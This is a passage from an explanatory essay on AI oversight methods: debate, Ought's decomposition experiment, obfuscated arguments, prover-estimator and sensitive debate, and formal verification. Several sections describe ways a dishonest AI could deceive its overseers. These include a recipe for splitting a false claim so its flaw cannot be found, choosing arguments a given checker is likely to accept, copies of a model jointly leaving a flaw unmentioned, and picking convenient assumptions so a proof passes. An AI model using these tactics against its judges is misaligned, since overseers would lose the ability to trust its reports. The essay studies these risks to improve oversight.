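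Debate relies on an opponent to decide what the judge looks at. In an example from Irving and colleagues, one AI system recommends Alaska for a holiday and another recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge then only has to decide whether that last reply is right, rather than weigh everything that could be said about the two places. The full case is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate follows one path through it. That path is good evidence about the whole tree only if both debaters choose their best moves. Irving and colleagues' formal results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest debater can always tell which of the opponent's claims is false.

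### Ought's experiment with film reviews

The research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether people who each see only one step of an argument can together judge the whole. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then argued for the claim with subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument. Each judge saw one step, either a subclaim with its quotations or the main claim with its subclaims, and estimated how likely the claim was to be true. The method accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

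Ought analysed 2,722 judgments on arguments about 49 reviews. When judges saw only the main claim, their median estimate was 50% for true and false claims alike, so they could not guess the answers from the claim alone. With the fullest arguments, which had about four steps each, the best setting accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. It judged about 69% of the claims correctly, compared with about 51% for rejecting every claim. Ought chose this setting after seeing the data, so the method would probably do worse on new reviews.

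Under another setting, nine false claims passed and twelve true ones failed. In eight of the nine, judges overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. One argument was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. Its subclaims were that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. The reviewer was actually pleased by the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point out this error in combining the subclaims because the rules allowed only quotations from the review.

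Ought concluded that the method can distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones but is brittle, because judges disagreed widely about the same step. It recommended larger arguments, clearer instructions and objections in the critic's own words. The data did not show whether splitting an argument into several steps worked better than presenting it whole.

In later experiments on debate, judges have usually read a whole exchange rather than an isolated step. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges in several of these experiments did better when two AI systems argued for opposing answers than when one system argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people answered questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries, and their accuracy rose from 41.3%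 before a debate to 57.6% after it. The paper also says that the benefit carried over to related topics, but its p-value for that comparison is 1.0, so the data provide no evidence that it did.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a procedure in which two AI systems settle their disagreements one step at a time. The weakest AI judge gained 6.3% on average from this procedure, while stronger judges did slightly worse with it. A judge who relies on the two systems' agreement can miss a mistake that both accept. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that tested oversight in four games. Debate did best, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

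### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported a serious problem with debate, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. When they asked people to debate physics problems, a debater defending a wrong answer could often build a long argument in which the honest opponent could not find the mistake, even though both knew that the conclusion was false.

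They also gave a recipe for such arguments. To defend a false statement F, a debater picks a statement A that nobody can settle and that seems as likely to be true as false. The debater then claims both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second claim is false. If A is false, the first claim is false, and the second counts as true because its condition fails. So exactly one of the two claims is false, but the opponent can't tell which.

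The debater can now split each claim P again by picking a new uncertain statement C and claiming both "if C, then P" and "if (if C, then P), then P". If P is true, both are true, but if P is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on C. Ten rounds of splitting turn one false claim into 1,024 claims, only one of which is false. A judge who checks a hundred of them at random has about a 10% chance of finding it.

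*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from arithmetic. A computer can quickly show that a large number is not prime without finding any of its factors. If n is an odd prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by n leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't give its factors, 7 and 13. For some numbers with hundreds of digits, nobody knows a practical way to find the factors. A dishonest debater who says that such a number is prime can divide the possible factors into ranges and claim that each range contains none. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to say which.

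A judge cannot reject every argument of this kind, because an honest argument may also be long and depend on every step. A dishonest opponent can then claim that it contains an error somewhere, which is the same complaint an honest opponent would make about a flawed argument. The judge could settle the matter by checking every step, but debate was meant to make that unnecessary.

Barnes and Christiano's historical parallel, wrong proofs that people had believed for years, is a loose one. With Roby's misquoted formula, and even with the false sentence in the groupoid paper, the hard part was getting somebody to look at the right line. In the factoring argument, a judge who looks at the right range still sees nothing wrong with it. Obfuscated arguments are therefore a worse problem for human checkers than the errors mathematicians have actually faced. A proof assistant would reject them, because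 it would require a proof for every range and none exists for the range that contains a factor.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only says how probable each subclaim is. Alice then picks one where she thinks Bob is wrong and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she is right about its direction, and loses if she is wrong.

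Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate is off by ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw in the same way in the next round, his error falls to about one point, and so does her possible gain, so she gains little from a flaw that she can't find herself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy of Alice's there is a Bob who keeps her gains small on average and needs only moderately more computation than she does, provided that each split has few parts. The proof doesn't show how to build this Bob, because its construction uses the true answers, but they hope that training would produce one.

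The new rules make honest arguments harder to defend. If a conclusion needs all ten of its steps and Bob gives each an independent 90% chance, the conclusion has about a 35% chance of being true. Bob can therefore cast serious doubt on a correct argument by doubting each step a little. To prevent this, Alice has to find a *stable* argument, where small errors about the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion.

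An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the combined answer has at most a probability ρε of changing. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug found it effective, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim that most studies found it effective. ρ is therefore 4, however many studies there are. If the conclusion instead needs every one of q steps to be correct, a single error is enough to overturn it, and ρ is q.

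A mathematical proof is usually an unstable argument. If Alice knows only an unstable argument for a true claim, the protocol rejects it, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe as erring on the side of safety. Applied to ordinary proofs, the protocol would have rejected both Kempe's flawed argument and Taylor and Wiles's correct one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and using debate for the rest.

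*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Bob can win at once by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of her argument. If Alice's claim is false, he has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false subclaim in each round. With ρ equal to 4 and three rounds, he catches her in at least 1 in 64 debates on average, and has a 99% chance of catching her in about 300. If each claim depended on all of 99 subclaims, a 99% chance would take about 4.5 million debates. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can use human judges only to answer questions.

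The work on prover-estimator debate also adds a case to the record of mathematical errors. In a footnote to the July 2026 version of their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the main theorem of an earlier preprint was wrong because of how they had defined stability. The old definition used conditional probabilities, while the corrected one uses the probability of each subclaim separately. Three researchers who are now co-authors found and fixed the error. In the acknowledgements, Brown-Cohen and colleagues thank Lean for refusing to accept Irving's incomplete understanding of earlier versions of the proof.

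Barnes praised the technical work but doubted that it should much change anyone's mind about obfuscated arguments, and she called the paper's title a bit misleading. A judge could always have avoided being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. She had wanted a way to tell those arguments from honest ones that are also long and delicate. She does not think the protocol solves her examples from 2020.

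This criticism seems right, and the paper's account of unstable arguments supports it. How much it matters depends on how often people and AI systems can find short, stable arguments for the systems' correct answers. Barnes thinks the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence, but she cites translation as a likely exception. A model that has learned a language from a lot of text may produce a correct translation without having any short argument for it that a person could follow.

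### The argument from the mathematical record

Mathematical proofs should be among the easiest things to check in small steps, yet readers missed flaws like the one in Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem for years, often because the flaw was not in any single step. A less trained person judging one piece of an AI system's policy advice, where the claims are vaguer, will probably miss more.

Much of the record is weak evidence against decomposition because it shows what happens when people don't check steps. Katz and Illusie found the gap in Wiles's proof by going through it line by line. Referees skip steps mainly because checking takes time, and debate addresses this by having the opponent tell the judge where to look. However, Appel and Haken, like Ought's judges, missed errors in steps they had checked.

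Mathematics has also had a few disputes that resemble debates. Hales's counterexamples soon discredited Hsiang's proof, but the dispute over Mochizuki's proof continues, and few outsiders can follow the step in question. An opponent therefore helps most when they can show the flaw to a judge who knows little about the rest of the argument.

AI companies can pay several people to judge the same step, while a journal usually settles for one technical referee. Extra judges help little if they all make the same mistake, as the group theorists did when they relied on the same wrong multiplier. Ought's data suggest that this is a real danger. For most steps, the judges on average gave the claim a better than 50% chance of being true, even when the expert had written it to be false. Asking more people and averaging their answers would only have made the wrong verdict look more certain. The best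 setting instead relied on nearly the most sceptical judge of each step.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* distinguishes how often a check passes a false claim from how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Having more people do the same check mainly reduces the second error rate. The paper's guarantees depend on knowing both rates for each use, and the history of refereeing doesn't provide either.

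AI systems can also look for flaws for the judge. GPT-6 Astra did something similar for the Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code, after being told which lemmas to compare. Li and colleagues note that developers have already trained models for mathematics by having one model criticise a proof and another criticise the criticism. Judging a specific objection is much easier than searching a long argument for one. But the critic has to find the flaw, which it can't do in an obfuscated argument, and then report it. If the author and the critic are copies of the same model, they may miss the same flaws, or their training may lead both to leave a flaw unmentioned.

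Finally, nine of the twelve flawed arguments had true conclusions, but this offers little reassurance about AI oversight, because mathematicians usually try to prove things they already have good reason to believe. Suppose a checker accepts every argument for a true conclusion and a tenth of those for false ones. If 95% of conclusions are true, only about 0.5% of the accepted ones are false. If half are true, about 9% of those accepted by the same checker are false. If an AI system chose a false conclusion in order to mislead, no repair to the argument could prove it. The system could also look for the arguments that this particular checker is most likely to accept.

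The mathematicians in the record were also honest. Wiles admitted that he could not justify the step Katz had asked about, whereas a dishonest author would have had another answer ready. Intent matters even when a proof assistant does the checking, since the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture exploited a combination of bugs that an honest proof would almost never encounter. Many errors by AI systems will be ordinary mistakes, and the history of refereeing is a better guide to those.

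### Where formal verification could help

An overseer can rely on formal proof only when the question has a formal statement. Li and colleagues give the example of an AI agent doing social science research. The agent should not calculate hundreds of statistics for different groups and then build its paper around the most surprising one. One could write a formal rule against that practice, but nobody can list in advance every way an analysis might mislead. Lean could confirm that a statistical method gives valid results under certain assumptions, but a person would still have to judge whether the data meet them.

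Software is the most promising exception, because people can often state precisely what a program should do. Proofs like the one AI agents wrote for their version of zlib would be valuable when an AI system writes more code than anyone can read. They could also cover the ordinary software around an AI model, such as a program that decides which files an agent may open. A proof could establish that, whatever the agent is trying to do, this program never grants access to a file outside an approved list, provided the operating system and hardware behave as the proof assumes.

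Formal proof cannot settle some facts about software. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a debate over a piece of code in which the outcome depends on which version of a library is running. A proof would have to assume the answer, but a person can look it up, so this is a good question to leave to a human judge.

Proving things about the AI model itself is harder, mainly because the properties that matter are hard to state. One can state exactly that a small change to a network's input must not change its output by more than a given amount, but nobody has a comparable definition of a model that is honest or does what its users intend. If Lean were combined with debate, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest, someone would also have to judge how the two parts fit together. For example, Lean could verify a calculation that a bridge will carry a certain load, while a person decides whether that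 load is realistic. If an AI system had chosen a low load to make the proof easier, Lean would still accept the proof.
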